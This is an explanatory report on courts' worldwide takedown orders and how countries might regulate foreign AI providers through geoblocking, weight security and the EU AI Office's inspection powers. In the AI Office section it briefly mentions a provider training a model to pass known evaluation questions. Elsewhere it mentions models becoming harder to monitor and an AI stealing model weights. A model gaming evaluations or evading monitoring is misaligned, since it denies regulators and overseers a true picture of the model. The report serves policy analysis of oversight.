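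The argument for worldwide orders is that a local order can leave the harm in place. If a website defrauds Canadians, hiding it from searches in Canada doesn't protect people elsewhere, and a determined Canadian can still find it. The argument against them is that one country would decide what everyone may see. If Brazil can issue worldwide orders, so can governments that censor criticism of themselves, and the strictest law on each subject would apply everywhere. The French judge in the Yahoo case avoided the problem by ordering a filter only for users in France.

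### Google v Equustek

Equustek, a small company in British Columbia, made devices that let industrial machines communicate. It accused a distributor, Datalink, of selling its products under another name and then using its trade secrets to make a rival device. Datalink ignored several court orders, left the province and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google agreed to remove 345 of Datalink's web pages from search results, but only on google.ca, and Datalink moved its goods to new pages. In 2014 a judge in British Columbia ordered Google to stop listing Datalink's websites anywhere in the world.

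Google took the case to the Supreme Court of Canada. By then it no longer disputed that the courts had power over it, only the order's worldwide reach, as the Court of Appeal for British Columbia recounts in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026). On 28 June 2017 Google lost by seven votes to two, according to Tomlinson (2017), in *Google Inc v Equustek Solutions, Supreme Court upholds worldwide Google blocking injunction*. The majority gave four main reasons:

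- Most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada, so an order covering only Canada would not have prevented the damage.
- Google could comply easily, by making a change in the place where it controlled its search engine.
- The order hardly affected free expression, because the websites were breaking court orders. Torys' *SCC Upholds Worldwide Ban on Certain Search Results* (2017) quotes the majority's view that the need to prevent irreparable harm "far outweighed" any such concern.
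- Google had not shown that it would break another country's law by complying. If it ever could, it was free to ask the Canadian courts to change the order.

The two dissenting judges objected that Google had done nothing wrong itself, that the supposedly temporary order was permanent in practice, and that there was little evidence it would work.

Google then sued in California to stop Equustek from enforcing the order in the United States. Loeb & Loeb's *Google LLC v Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017) lists Google's three grounds: the First Amendment, international comity, and Section 230, an American statute that protects online services from liability for what other people publish. Equustek did not defend the case. In November the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Google on Section 230 and left the other two grounds undecided (*Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion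 for Preliminary Injunctive Relief*, 2017). The blog internetcases quotes the judge's warning that the Canadian order "threatens free speech on the global internet".

Google took this ruling back to British Columbia and asked the court to lift the worldwide order. In 2018 a judge refused, because the American court had ruled only that nobody in the United States could make Google remove the links, not that removing them would break American law. A provider that wants to resist a worldwide order on this basis therefore has to find a foreign law that forbids compliance, and such laws are much rarer than laws that permit what the order prohibits.

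### Google v CNIL and Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook

The EU's highest court considered worldwide orders twice in the autumn of 2019. The first case followed from the Google Spain ruling, which had given people a right to have certain results removed from searches for their names. The French privacy authority, the CNIL, told Google to remove the links from every version of its search engine whenever it granted such a request. Google refused, and in March 2016 the CNIL fined it €100,000, as SCL's *CJEU rules search engines do not have to carry out global de-referencing* (2019) reports.

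In *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that removing links from search results worldwide would protect people best and that the EU could legislate for it. But many countries do not recognise a right to have links removed, or strike a different balance between privacy and the public's access to information. The EU's legislators had not considered how to strike that balance for the rest of the world. EU law therefore required Google to remove the links only from the EU versions of its search engine, and to discourage people in the EU from reaching them through other versions.

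European Law Blog's *Google v CNIL Case C-507/17* (2019) says that the judgment rules out worldwide removal "at first glance". But the judges added that EU law does not prohibit a national authority from ordering worldwide removal after weighing the rights involved. France's highest administrative court annulled the CNIL's fine against Google in March 2020 because no French statute gave the CNIL the power to order worldwide removal.

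Nine days after the Google ruling, the same court ruled on a case brought by Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician. A Facebook user had called her a "corrupt oaf" and a "lousy traitor of the people", and the Austrian courts found this unlawful. Facebook blocked the post in Austria, but she wanted it removed worldwide. The judges held that the EU's E-Commerce Directive did not stop an Austrian court from ordering this, as long as the order respected "relevant international law", but they did not explain what that law requires.

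The rulings look contradictory because the court was deciding different questions. In the Google case it decided what EU law itself requires, and in the Facebook case whether EU law forbids a national court to go further. Together, the rulings mean that EU law neither requires nor prohibits a worldwide order in such cases, so national courts and legislatures decide. The CNIL also wanted a general rule for every successful request, whereas the Austrian courts had examined one post. A judge can weigh other countries' interests much more easily for a single post, though that would not necessarily favour the politician. American law would very probably protect the insults as political opinion, so a worldwide order would keep Americans from reading something they have a right to read.

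### eSafety Commissioner v X Corp

On 15 April 2024 a man stabbed a bishop during a sermon in a church in Sydney. The next day the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, sent X a removal notice for 65 posts containing an 11-second video of the attack. Some other platforms had removed the video completely, but X agreed to geoblock the posts, so that people with Australian internet addresses could not open them.

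The regulator replied that this was insufficient because many Australians use virtual private networks (VPNs), which route their traffic through other countries. It argued that X would have to hide the posts from everyone to be sure of hiding them from all Australians. In the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Justice Kennett agreed with much of this argument. The statute defined removal as making material inaccessible to users in Australia. He held that these users included people in Australia using VPNs, so the geoblock did not achieve removal.

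The regulator lost anyway, because the statute required only "all reasonable steps" towards removal. The test was what Australia could reasonably require. Kennett had no doubt that X could reasonably have chosen to delete the posts, which American law would have allowed, but a worldwide order would govern an American company's decisions and its dealings with users who had no connection with Australia. He would not assume that Parliament intended this without a clear statement. Experts for both sides also agreed that an American court would not enforce the order, and people could still find the video on other sites.

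This was an interim ruling on whether to extend a temporary injunction, and the regulator dropped the case in June 2024, before any trial. It is still the clearest answer to the argument that a worldwide block is justified because people can get around a local one. Kennett accepted that they could, but treated this as only one consideration in deciding what was reasonable.

### The intimate image in British Columbia

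In March 2025 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered X to remove and delete an intimate image of a woman, whom it calls TR, that someone had posted without her consent. X blocked the posts in Canada but left them up elsewhere. In September, in *Re X Corp* (2025), tribunal vice-chair Eric Regehr fined the company C$100,000, the maximum.

Regehr did not rely on Equustek, because the order against Google came from a court's general power to grant injunctions, while his came from a statute that expressly listed removal and deletion. He had no authority to decide whether the province's constitutional powers extended that far, so he presumed that they did. He found that geoblocking was "really not a solution at all", since TR had to live with knowing that most people in the world could still see the image.

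X asked the provincial Supreme Court to overturn the penalty. Sharma (2025), the province's attorney general, called the challenge deeply disturbing and accused X of fighting the decision instead of supporting a survivor of abuse. TR meanwhile applied for a second penalty because the image was still online.

*X can’t be ordered to delete intimate image from platform* (Steacy, 2026) reports that Regehr refused on 2 November 2026. X had presented much more evidence this time, including an expert's opinion that the image would not be illegal in the United States. Regehr found that X had still not complied with the strict terms of his order, but had made "every reasonable effort" to do so by geoblocking the image. *B.C. tribunal rules X can’t be fined* (The Canadian Press, 2026) quotes his description of a court decision, apparently Kennett's, against governing "a foreign corporation's operations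 in a foreign country".

News reports differ on what happened to the original fine. The Canadian Press wrote that Regehr was reversing it, but according to Steacy's more detailed report, he only declined to impose another. Steacy also wrote that the Supreme Court had not published a decision on X's challenge to the original fine. That court could still say more about how far the statute reaches, a question the tribunal decided in opposite ways within 14 months.

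### What a worldwide order needs

No court has set out a single test for worldwide orders, but three considerations explain most of the results. The court needs a clear legal basis for acting beyond its country's borders. The conduct should be unlawful in most countries, or at least protected in few. And the court has to weigh the interests of other states, especially those whose residents would lose something.

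| Case | Legal basis | Unlawful in most countries? | Other states' interests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equustek | General power to grant injunctions | Probably, since it involved stolen trade secrets | Google named no foreign law it would break | Worldwide order |
| Google v CNIL | None in EU law | No, many countries have no such right | Countries balance privacy and information differently | EU only |
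| Glawischnig-Piesczek | Austrian law | Doubtful for insults to a politician | Left to the Austrian courts | Worldwide order allowed but not required |
| eSafety v X | "Reasonable steps", which was too vague | No, X could lawfully show the video in the US | Users abroad had no connection with Australia | Australia only |
| X in British Columbia (2026) | A statute that lists deletion | X's expert said the image was legal in the US | Deletion would control operations abroad | Canada only |

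The British Columbia dispute suggests that a legal basis is not enough for a worldwide order. Although the statute explicitly mentioned deletion, the tribunal still interpreted it in light of comity. The court also has to see a practical need for the wider order. In Equustek, most of the harm was happening abroad, whereas the stabbing video would have stayed available on other sites whatever X did.

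The second consideration is probably the least reliable. The Canadian majority more or less assumed that other countries would also object to Datalink's conduct, and required Google to prove otherwise. That is reasonable for trade secrets but would be risky for speech, because a company may not know the law of 190 countries and may delete something rather than find out whether it is legal. Techdirt's *X And Canada Fight Over Takedowns And They’re Both Wrong* calls Equustek a "radical departure" from traditional limits on jurisdiction.

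### Refusing requests from one country

These cases concerned particular links, posts and images, which a company can hide in one country and show in another. Orders about AI models vary much more in how far a provider can limit their effects to one country.

An order to refuse a class of requests from one country is the easiest kind to confine to that country. If Brazil orders the provider to stop recommending doses of a certain medicine to people in Brazil, the provider can filter those answers there without changing its answers elsewhere. Some people will get around the filter, but under Kennett's approach that would not by itself entitle Brazil to a worldwide refusal.

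Such an order is harder to write than an order about a post. In the Facebook case, the EU court allowed orders to cover reworded versions of an unlawful post, but only if the differences did not force the company to make its own legal assessment. A model generates a new answer each time, so a court cannot list the forbidden answers in advance. It has to describe a class of answers, and the provider has to judge which requests would lead to them. If the description is vague, a cautious provider will refuse harmless questions too. This is tolerable when it affects only Brazilians under a Brazilian law, but much worse when the order applies worldwide.

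### Retraining or withdrawing a model

An order to retrain a model changes its weights, and the provider may use the same weights to answer people in every country. The provider can avoid a worldwide effect by keeping two versions, a retrained one for Brazil and the original for everyone else. Fine-tuning a second version is fairly cheap, but the provider then has to test both versions, run them on separate servers and repeat the work for every update. It might accept that cost for Brazil, which has more than 200 million people, but probably not for a country as small as Iceland.

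If the court orders the provider to remove certain material from the training data and retrain the model, keeping a separate version for Brazil is no longer realistic because it would require a second full training run. The provider would instead change the model for everyone or leave the country. The order would therefore have a worldwide effect even if it mentioned only Brazil.

A provider can withdraw a model from one country, such as Brazil, by geoblocking the whole service there, or from every country by deleting the model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a Californian photo company, delete the face recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. The United States had a good claim to do this to an American company, but the same order from Brazil would take a model away from people in a hundred other countries because of a breach of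 Brazilian law. An order can also cut off more people than its text covers. In June 2026, Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, so it switched its models off for both.

Clearview's dispute with British Columbia is the closest case to an order against a model. In 2021 the province's privacy commissioner ordered the company to make "best efforts" to stop collecting facial data from people in British Columbia without their consent, and to delete what it already had. Clearview objected that it could not do this for one province, although it had agreed to similar steps for residents of Illinois. The Court of Appeal upheld the order in February 2026 and considered "best efforts" a sensible way to make Clearview explain what it could do.

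The order against Clearview protects only people in British Columbia, but it changes the service for every customer, because police in Texas cannot match a face that Clearview has deleted. This seems acceptable, since the order concerns local people's own data. The order would be harder to defend if Clearview had to delete the whole database because it could not tell who lived where. Requiring only "best efforts" leaves room to avoid that result, and an order to remove something from a model could set the same standard.

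### Securing the weights

To be useful, an order to secure a model's weights has to cover every copy, whatever country it is in. If the provider keeps identical copies at five sites, a thief needs only the worst-guarded one, so an order that covered only the servers that handle Brazilian users' requests would achieve very little.

The usual objection to worldwide orders is weaker against the security order, because better security in Virginia does not stop anyone in Texas from asking the model a question. It also makes residents of other countries safer. The main cost falls on the provider, which may pass some of it on in higher prices.

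Kennett's other objection, to control over a foreign company's conduct, still applies. A Brazilian judge who specified locks, staff checks and network rules for a building in Virginia would be exercising that kind of control. Some of those rules could also conflict with American employment law or the US government's own security requirements. Brazil would do better to order a result, such as protection against a specified level of attacker, and let the provider choose the method. Better still, it could make that protection a condition of selling in Brazil, since the provider could then choose not to sell there.

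### Mass-casualty weapons

Broad agreement that a harm is grave strengthens the case for a worldwide order. Almost every state has joined the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has required all states since 2004 to outlaw helping non-state groups make them. If Brazil ordered a provider to refuse such help everywhere, no government could easily claim that its residents had a right to it. A government could more easily make that claim about insults to an Austrian politician.

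The need for a worldwide order is also greater here than in any of the decided cases. A filter that applied only in Brazil would hardly protect Brazilians from an engineered virus, because an attacker in Texas could ask the model for help and the virus would spread to Brazil on its own. The Canadian majority's argument that only a worldwide order could prevent the harm applies better to this danger than to Datalink's sales.

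But agreement about weapons does not settle which answers a model should refuse. Governments can condemn a category of content and still disagree about individual cases, as with intimate images. The United States passed a law in 2025 that makes platforms remove many such images within 48 hours of a valid request, yet X's expert still said that TR's image would not be illegal there. In biology, the disputed cases would include questions about how viruses spread or become resistant to drugs, which vaccine researchers routinely ask.

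Suppose people ask a model 50 million harmless biology questions a week, 3% of them from Brazil, and a stricter filter wrongly blocks one in a thousand. A worldwide order would deprive people outside Brazil of 48,500 useful answers every week. That loss may be justified to prevent a pandemic, but their governments have an interest in the decision, and a Brazilian court would need to take that interest into account. The argument for a worldwide order is therefore strongest for detailed instructions that have hardly any peaceful use, and gets weaker as the order extends to general knowledge.

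The seriousness of a danger also cannot replace the legal basis for an order. A judge who followed Kennett would not read a vague duty to take "reasonable steps" as a power over users everywhere just because the danger was a virus instead of a video. Brazil's legislature would have to say that it wanted worldwide refusals, define the help it meant, and ideally let a provider return to court if another country's law required something different. Other countries would have much more reason to respect an order under such a law than the one against X. If the provider's home country agreed about the danger, it could also issue the same order itself, with far less doubt about its reach.

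## Geoblocking a model

An order that covers only Brazil depends on the provider knowing which requests come from Brazil. The provider has to infer a user's location from technical and commercial signals, any of which can indicate the wrong country.

### How a provider locates a user

The most common signal of a user's location is the IP address. Several companies sell databases that match blocks of addresses to places. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) checked four of these databases against 37,302 observations from known positions in 175 countries. Each database gave the wrong country in fewer than 1% of cases. That is a big improvement on 2000, when experts thought Yahoo could identify about 70% of its French visitors.

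The databases are much less accurate within a country. The median error was 3 to 16 km for fixed connections but 179 to 207 km for mobile ones, partly because mobile operators share addresses among customers across wide areas. In Africa, about two-thirds or more of the estimates were off by over 100 km. This hardly matters for a law that covers all of Brazil, but it would for a law that covers one Canadian province or American state.

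Marques and Gasser (2026), in *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers*, tested databases against a physical limit. Signals in optical fibre travel about 204 km per millisecond, so if a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request, the other machine is at most 1,020 km away. A database that places it in a country beyond that distance must be wrong. On 30 June 2026, the four databases passed this test for 93.6% to 98.7% of IPv4 addresses, the older format, and 80.7% to 89.0% of IPv6 addresses. Both researchers work for IPinfo, whose database did best. Their sample also included many routers and servers, which may explain why the results are worse than those of Nabi and colleagues. For ordinary users, the estimate of under 1% is probably more accurate.

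Neither study shows how well the databases work against people who hide their location. When someone connects through a VPN, a database can locate the VPN's server correctly and still be wrong about where the user is. RTÉ reports that some people in China use VPNs to reach American chatbots, much as Australians could get around X's geoblock of the stabbing video.

Providers can compare the IP address with other signals:

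| Signal | What it suggests | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Billing details | The country of the card or billing address | An employer or reseller abroad pays |
| Phone number | The country that issued the number | The user has moved, or the number is someone else's |
| Identity document | Nationality or legal residence | The holder is living or travelling elsewhere |
| Business registration | The company's legal home | Its staff or customers are in other countries |
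| Cloud region | Where the customer's software runs | The customer chose the region for price or speed |

How much a provider asks for depends on the product. OpenAI requires a phone number for a customer's first API key but no longer for a ChatGPT account (*What does phone verification look like?*). For certain models and features, it may also ask for a government identity document from a supported country, or a company's registered address and official number (*API Organization Verification*). Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar checks for "a few use cases".

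The signals can also conflict. Someone with a Brazilian card and phone number who connects from Lisbon may be a tourist, or may be at home in São Paulo using a VPN. If the provider applies Brazil's rules, it wrongly restricts the tourist, but if it doesn't, the VPN user escapes them. A regulator should probably specify which mistake it prefers, because the provider otherwise has a commercial reason to choose the more permissive one.

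Resellers are a bigger problem, because the provider sees the reseller's card, phone number and address instead of the user's. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that sell access to leading models without regional limits. Researchers had used them in 187 academic papers, mostly from institutions in places such as China, where providers restrict access. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services.

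The buyers may not get the model they pay for. Zhang and colleagues tested three resellers in depth, and 11 of the 24 model connections they examined failed a check of the model's identity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered about 84% of the questions in a medical test through Google's own API, but only about 37% through the resellers. If a developer in a blocked country turns to a reseller, a geoblock meant to protect patients could therefore worsen the advice they receive.

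Weak signals still help providers find organised evasion afterwards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. Anthropic traced the accounts partly through IP addresses and shared payment methods. By then the accounts had exchanged more than 16 million messages with its models.

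### API customers and their users

A website's operator usually knows very little about a visitor beyond their IP address. An API provider has the developer's account and payment record, and perhaps a company registration, but it may know nothing about the people who use the developer's app.

In the running example, the Brazilian patient's question reaches the provider from the French developer's server, so a filter that the provider applies only to requests from Brazilian addresses would miss it. The developer can see that the patient is in Brazil, but the provider's information, though accurate, is about its customer, the developer.

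Providers mostly use their terms to keep other companies' apps from offering a model in excluded countries. OpenAI's *Supported Countries and Territories* says that "accessing or offering access" outside the listed countries may lead to a blocked or suspended account, so an app's developer is responsible for geoblocking it. The Commission's guidelines similarly let a provider keep its model off the EU market by also excluding other companies' apps.

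It would be better for developers to attach the user's country to every request, so that the provider could apply the right filter without learning who the user is. Developers could lie about the country, and the provider would have to read people's medical questions to look for signs of it, such as an app that reports only French users but sends questions that mention Brazilian pharmacies. Ansari observes that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and that how much of it privacy law allows is unsettled.

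### Location, nationality and ownership

A block can depend on a user's location, their nationality or who owns their employer. These criteria can point to different countries for the same user. For an American engineer in Frankfurt who works for a Chinese company's subsidiary, the countries are Germany, the United States and China respectively.

Nationality is the hardest attribute to check, which is why Anthropic switched off two models for everyone in June 2026. A French student in Boston may have an American address, bank card and phone number. Even her passport would not have shown whether the order applied to her, because the order did not cover permanent residents.

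Nationality is even harder to check when the customer is a business. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies build models into internal tools, automated agents and code-management systems. Their employees can use a model without logging in to the provider's site, so the employer would have to check the status of every employee and contractor whose requests reach the model.

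Ownership is easier to check because there are far fewer companies than people, and companies have to register. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to businesses with majority owners from countries such as China, including their operations abroad, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reports that the rule covers direct or indirect ownership above 50%. Anthropic reasoned that governments could compel such companies to share data, and that subsidiaries could pass its technology to military and intelligence services.

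Indirect ownership can be difficult to calculate. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Germany. Multiplying the shares gives the Chinese company 36% of the German firm, which is below the limit. But each stake is a majority, so the Chinese company can probably control the German firm. American sanctions rules assess ownership at each step and would count the German firm as majority-owned. A provider that wants to stop governments from using subsidiaries should also assess ownership at each step.

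Location is the right criterion for most safety laws. Brazil, for example, wants to protect patients in Brazil, whatever their nationality. Nationality and ownership suit laws meant to keep a capability away from particular governments.

### Which safety measures can differ by country

A provider can vary a safety measure by country if the measure works on each request separately. Ansari lists twenty ways to govern a model while people are using it, and finds that fifteen already have commercial technology behind them. Several would be easy to adapt to a single country:

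- **Output filters.** A separate program can check each answer against the rules of the user's country. xAI promised a filter of this kind when it said it would block some Grok images only where they were illegal.
- **Rate limits.** Providers already cap how many requests an account can make. A country could require a lower cap for customers who have not proved their identity, although a customer with many fraudulent accounts can get around it.
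- **Customer checks.** The provider could ask Brazilian laboratories for a licence number before answering advanced questions about viruses.
- **Permissions for agents.** The provider could let agents order medicines for users in one country but not in another.

Ansari counts a mechanism as deployable if companies already use the underlying technology, even if a regulator could not yet verify that it works. He rates output filters as adequate only against users and deployers with few resources. None of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a state that runs a model on its own servers, because the state can leave out the filters and limits. Most also do nothing about a developer who behaves badly during training. These shortcomings matter a great deal for a rule about biological weapons but little for one about medicine doses, since the typical patient is not trying to defeat the filter.

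A model's trained behaviour is harder to vary by country unless the provider keeps a second, fine-tuned version. The provider can approximate one by adding an instruction, such as "do not recommend doses", to each request from Brazil. This costs almost nothing, but the model may not always follow the instruction, and a determined user may be able to get around it with prompts.

Most testing before release can't differ by country either. If a test for France shows that a model can help someone make a pathogen, the provider knows this about the model in every country where it is served. The release date can differ, though. A provider could launch in Brazil while it finishes the tests that France requires, so Brazilians would use the model before anyone had the results. Some tests are relevant only in certain countries. For example, a provider could reasonably skip checking medical advice in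 Portuguese for countries where few people speak the language.

Weight security varies least from country to country, because a thief can run a stolen copy anywhere. Ansari reports that the large vendors let customers choose which regions process their requests, but that this choice does not protect copies of the weights in other regions or limit who receives the answers.

Ansari argues that much of the world has real leverage only over how providers deploy models, because it hosts so little of the computing. Brazil can get its own filters and customer checks with little effect on anyone else, but the measures that would do most to prevent a worldwide disaster mostly can't be applied only in Brazil.

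### Leaving a market

A provider that cannot adapt a model to one country's rules at a reasonable cost can geoblock the whole service there. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, treats withdrawal as an ordinary response to regulation, along with compliance and evasion. Evasion here means moving an activity to a more permissive country while still serving customers in the original one. Withdrawal becomes more likely when countries' rules differ a lot, because a provider that makes separate regional versions loses the savings from selling one product everywhere.

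Withholding AI models from Europe has been fairly uncommon. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studied 375 language models released between June 2018 and May 2026. At least 11% of releases from companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reached the EU late or not at all. Data protection law is among the usual reasons, according to Euronews (2026). GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no such case among public releases in the first five months of 2026. It suggests that companies now have more experienced compliance teams and that regulators have clarified how privacy law applies. It adds that American national security policy may now be the greater barrier for Europeans.

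A company's stated reason for withholding a product from a market is not always its only reason. In 2024, Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Taylor Wessing (2024) found the connection between the delay and Apple's concerns unclear, and asked whether Apple also had strategic motives. Delaying a product can put pressure on a regulator whether or not the law requires the delay.

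A company that withdraws from a region may withhold only some of its models. Meta decided to exclude the EU from its image-reading Llama models during a dispute with privacy regulators over training on Europeans' data, but still planned to offer a text-only model there, according to The Decoder's *Meta's future open source AI models won't launch in the EU*. The exclusion later appeared in the policies for Llama 3.3 and Llama 4.

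Under the rules in Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, an engineer who lives in the EU may use the models in her work for a company based elsewhere, but not for her own project. Europeans could also still use products that foreign companies built on the models, so they remained exposed to most of whatever risk the models posed to users, even though they had lost the right to build with them.

There is a good argument that a provider's exit can still show regulation working. If a provider declines to meet a country's conditions for selling there, residents do not receive a service their legislature considers unsafe. The provider loses revenue until it improves the product, which is why OpenAI made changes and returned to Italy within a month in 2023. But withdrawing a service can also put pressure on the government. In February 2021, Facebook blocked news in Australia over a law that would make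 it pay publishers, and restored it about a week later, after the government agreed to amend the law.

The opposing argument is that a provider's exit from a country leaves the danger in place. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, makes this point about Italy's order against DeepSeek, which left the weights freely downloadable. Even when a provider keeps its weights private, leaving Brazil does not stop an attacker in Texas from using the model. A Brazilian hospital, however, could not use the same model to find flaws in its software before an attacker did. Brazil would also lose much of its influence over the provider, because the provider would no longer have Brazilian revenue to protect.

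Which argument is stronger depends on the harm. If a model gives bad advice about medicines, withdrawing it from a country protects most of the people that country's law was meant to protect, provided they don't switch to something worse. Withdrawal protects almost nobody if the danger is a pandemic or stolen weights, and it leaves the country no safer than its neighbours.

Providers would have less reason to leave a market if several countries set the same condition. Suppose a safeguard costs a provider $30 million a year, and the provider earns $10 million a year in Brazil. If only Brazil requires the safeguard, the provider saves money by leaving, and the model stays as dangerous as before. If five countries with markets of that size require it, leaving them all would cost the provider $50 million a year, so installing the safeguard is cheaper.

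## Making a provider abroad answer, open its model and pay

A Brazilian regulator can find out what a model tells patients by asking it questions, but the answers won't show how well the provider guards the weights. Nor will they show that the provider tested whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, because an untested model gives much the same everyday answers as a tested one. That evidence has to come from records, machines and people in California or Virginia, where Brazil has no power to search. Brazil therefore has to use whatever pressure it can apply at home to make the company hand the evidence over.

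### The Microsoft Ireland case and the CLOUD Act

Criminal investigators had this problem before AI regulators did. In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug case. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but refused to hand over the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. The government replied that no search in Ireland was needed, since Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from the United States.

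The federal appeals court in New York ruled for Microsoft in July 2016. The warrant relied on a 1986 statute that did not mention data abroad. The court thought the statute mainly protected users' privacy, and that Microsoft would invade the customer's privacy in Ireland, where it would collect the emails. The ruling made investigations depend on where a company stored a file, and some companies' software moved files between countries automatically.

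The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018, but Congress settled the question before the Court ruled. The CLOUD Act, which became law on 23 March, requires a communications or cloud company subject to American jurisdiction to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. The government obtained a new warrant, and the Supreme Court dismissed the old case as moot.

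The CLOUD Act also allows agreements that let foreign investigators send orders straight to American companies. Britain and Australia have such agreements. Brazil does not, but its Supreme Federal Court held in February 2023 that Brazilian authorities may demand data from foreign internet companies operating in Brazil without first asking the US government for help under a treaty.

### Control over weights and test records

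The CLOUD Act itself is of little use to a safety regulator, because it covers customers' data in criminal investigations, but the principle behind it is more useful. Even before the Act, American courts had long ordered companies to produce their own business records from abroad if the companies controlled those records. A provider's test reports are business records.

A test based on who controls the weights also works better than one based on where they are stored. A provider may keep identical copies in Virginia, Ireland and Singapore, and can delete one or add another in an afternoon. A regulator that relied on location would have to know where the copies were that day.

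The company that receives the order must itself control the records. A parent company can usually obtain its subsidiary's documents, but a sales office in São Paulo probably can't obtain the safety team's results from San Francisco, so Brazil would have to address its order to the parent. An order also produces only records that exist. If the provider never ran a test, the regulator will get no results, although it can reasonably treat the missing results as evidence.

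Handing over a model's weights also creates a security risk, because every copy needs guarding. When Microsoft gives the police a copy of some emails, the danger to anyone else is small. If 20 governments each demanded a copy of a frontier model's weights, a thief would have 20 more places to steal them from. A regulator should therefore normally examine the model on the provider's own machines and ask for copies of only the paperwork.

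### The AI Office's powers

The EU has given its regulator the most detailed powers of this kind. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, Marcelin (2026) explains that only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. A provider therefore can't play one national authority off against another, as companies can under the GDPR.

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can request the documentation that the AI Act requires providers to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. The provider or its representative must reply.

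The AI Office can then evaluate the model if the information it received was insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model through an API or other means, including source code.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules adopted in July, lets the Commission request access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. An API alone would show the AI Office roughly what a customer sees, with the provider's filters in place. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record the evaluation. Otherwise, the provider could see the test questions and train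 the model to pass them.

These rules still don't let the Commission send inspectors to a data centre in Virginia. If the provider refuses access, the Commission can fine it but can't enter its premises and seize the weights. Remote access is better for checking the model than for checking security. Someone in Brussels can measure how often a model helps with a dangerous request, but will learn less about whether a technician could carry the weights out on a disk.

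Under Article 93, the Commission can require corrective or risk-mitigation measures and, in serious cases, request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. A provider can withdraw a model served through its API by cutting off European customers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

The July rules add an emergency power to keep a model off the market before the Commission opens formal proceedings. The Commission can use it if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it finds an infringement at first sight. A provider might challenge this power in court, because the AI Act authorised the Commission to write rules on how it conducts evaluations and fining proceedings, and an interim ban on a product arguably goes beyond procedure.

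Finally, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to its *Article 101* page. A provider with a turnover of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion, while the €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The maximum is the same whether a provider breaks the safety rules, withholds information, refuses access or ignores a demand under Article 93. This is sensible, because a lower maximum for withholding information would reward providers for hiding a serious breach. But the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and EU judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

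### The first requests and the people reading the answers

The AI Office first used these powers in the last week of August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described the questions to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain their cybersecurity and the physical protection of their infrastructure, including how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

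Not every leading developer received these questions, because the Commission had already been talking closely with some of them. The Commission sent separate requests about copyright to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, notes that the document was titled "Simple request for information". The mild title reflects a procedure that escalates in steps. If a company does not respond, Euractiv explains, the Commission can send another request, and the company then risks a fine for not responding.

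The AI Office prefers to start even more gently, with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission says the office held these with providers during the year before it could enforce the rules. A willing company probably reveals more in a dialogue than in reply to a formal letter, since its engineers can explain things that nobody wrote down. Dialogue is less useful with a company that has something to hide, and it leaves outsiders unable to judge how strict the AI Office is.

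By 6 December the Commission had announced no fine and no restriction on a frontier model under its new powers. Its latest questions to OpenAI and Anthropic go beyond the summer's agent incidents to reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Uuk describes an open letter from three nonprofits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

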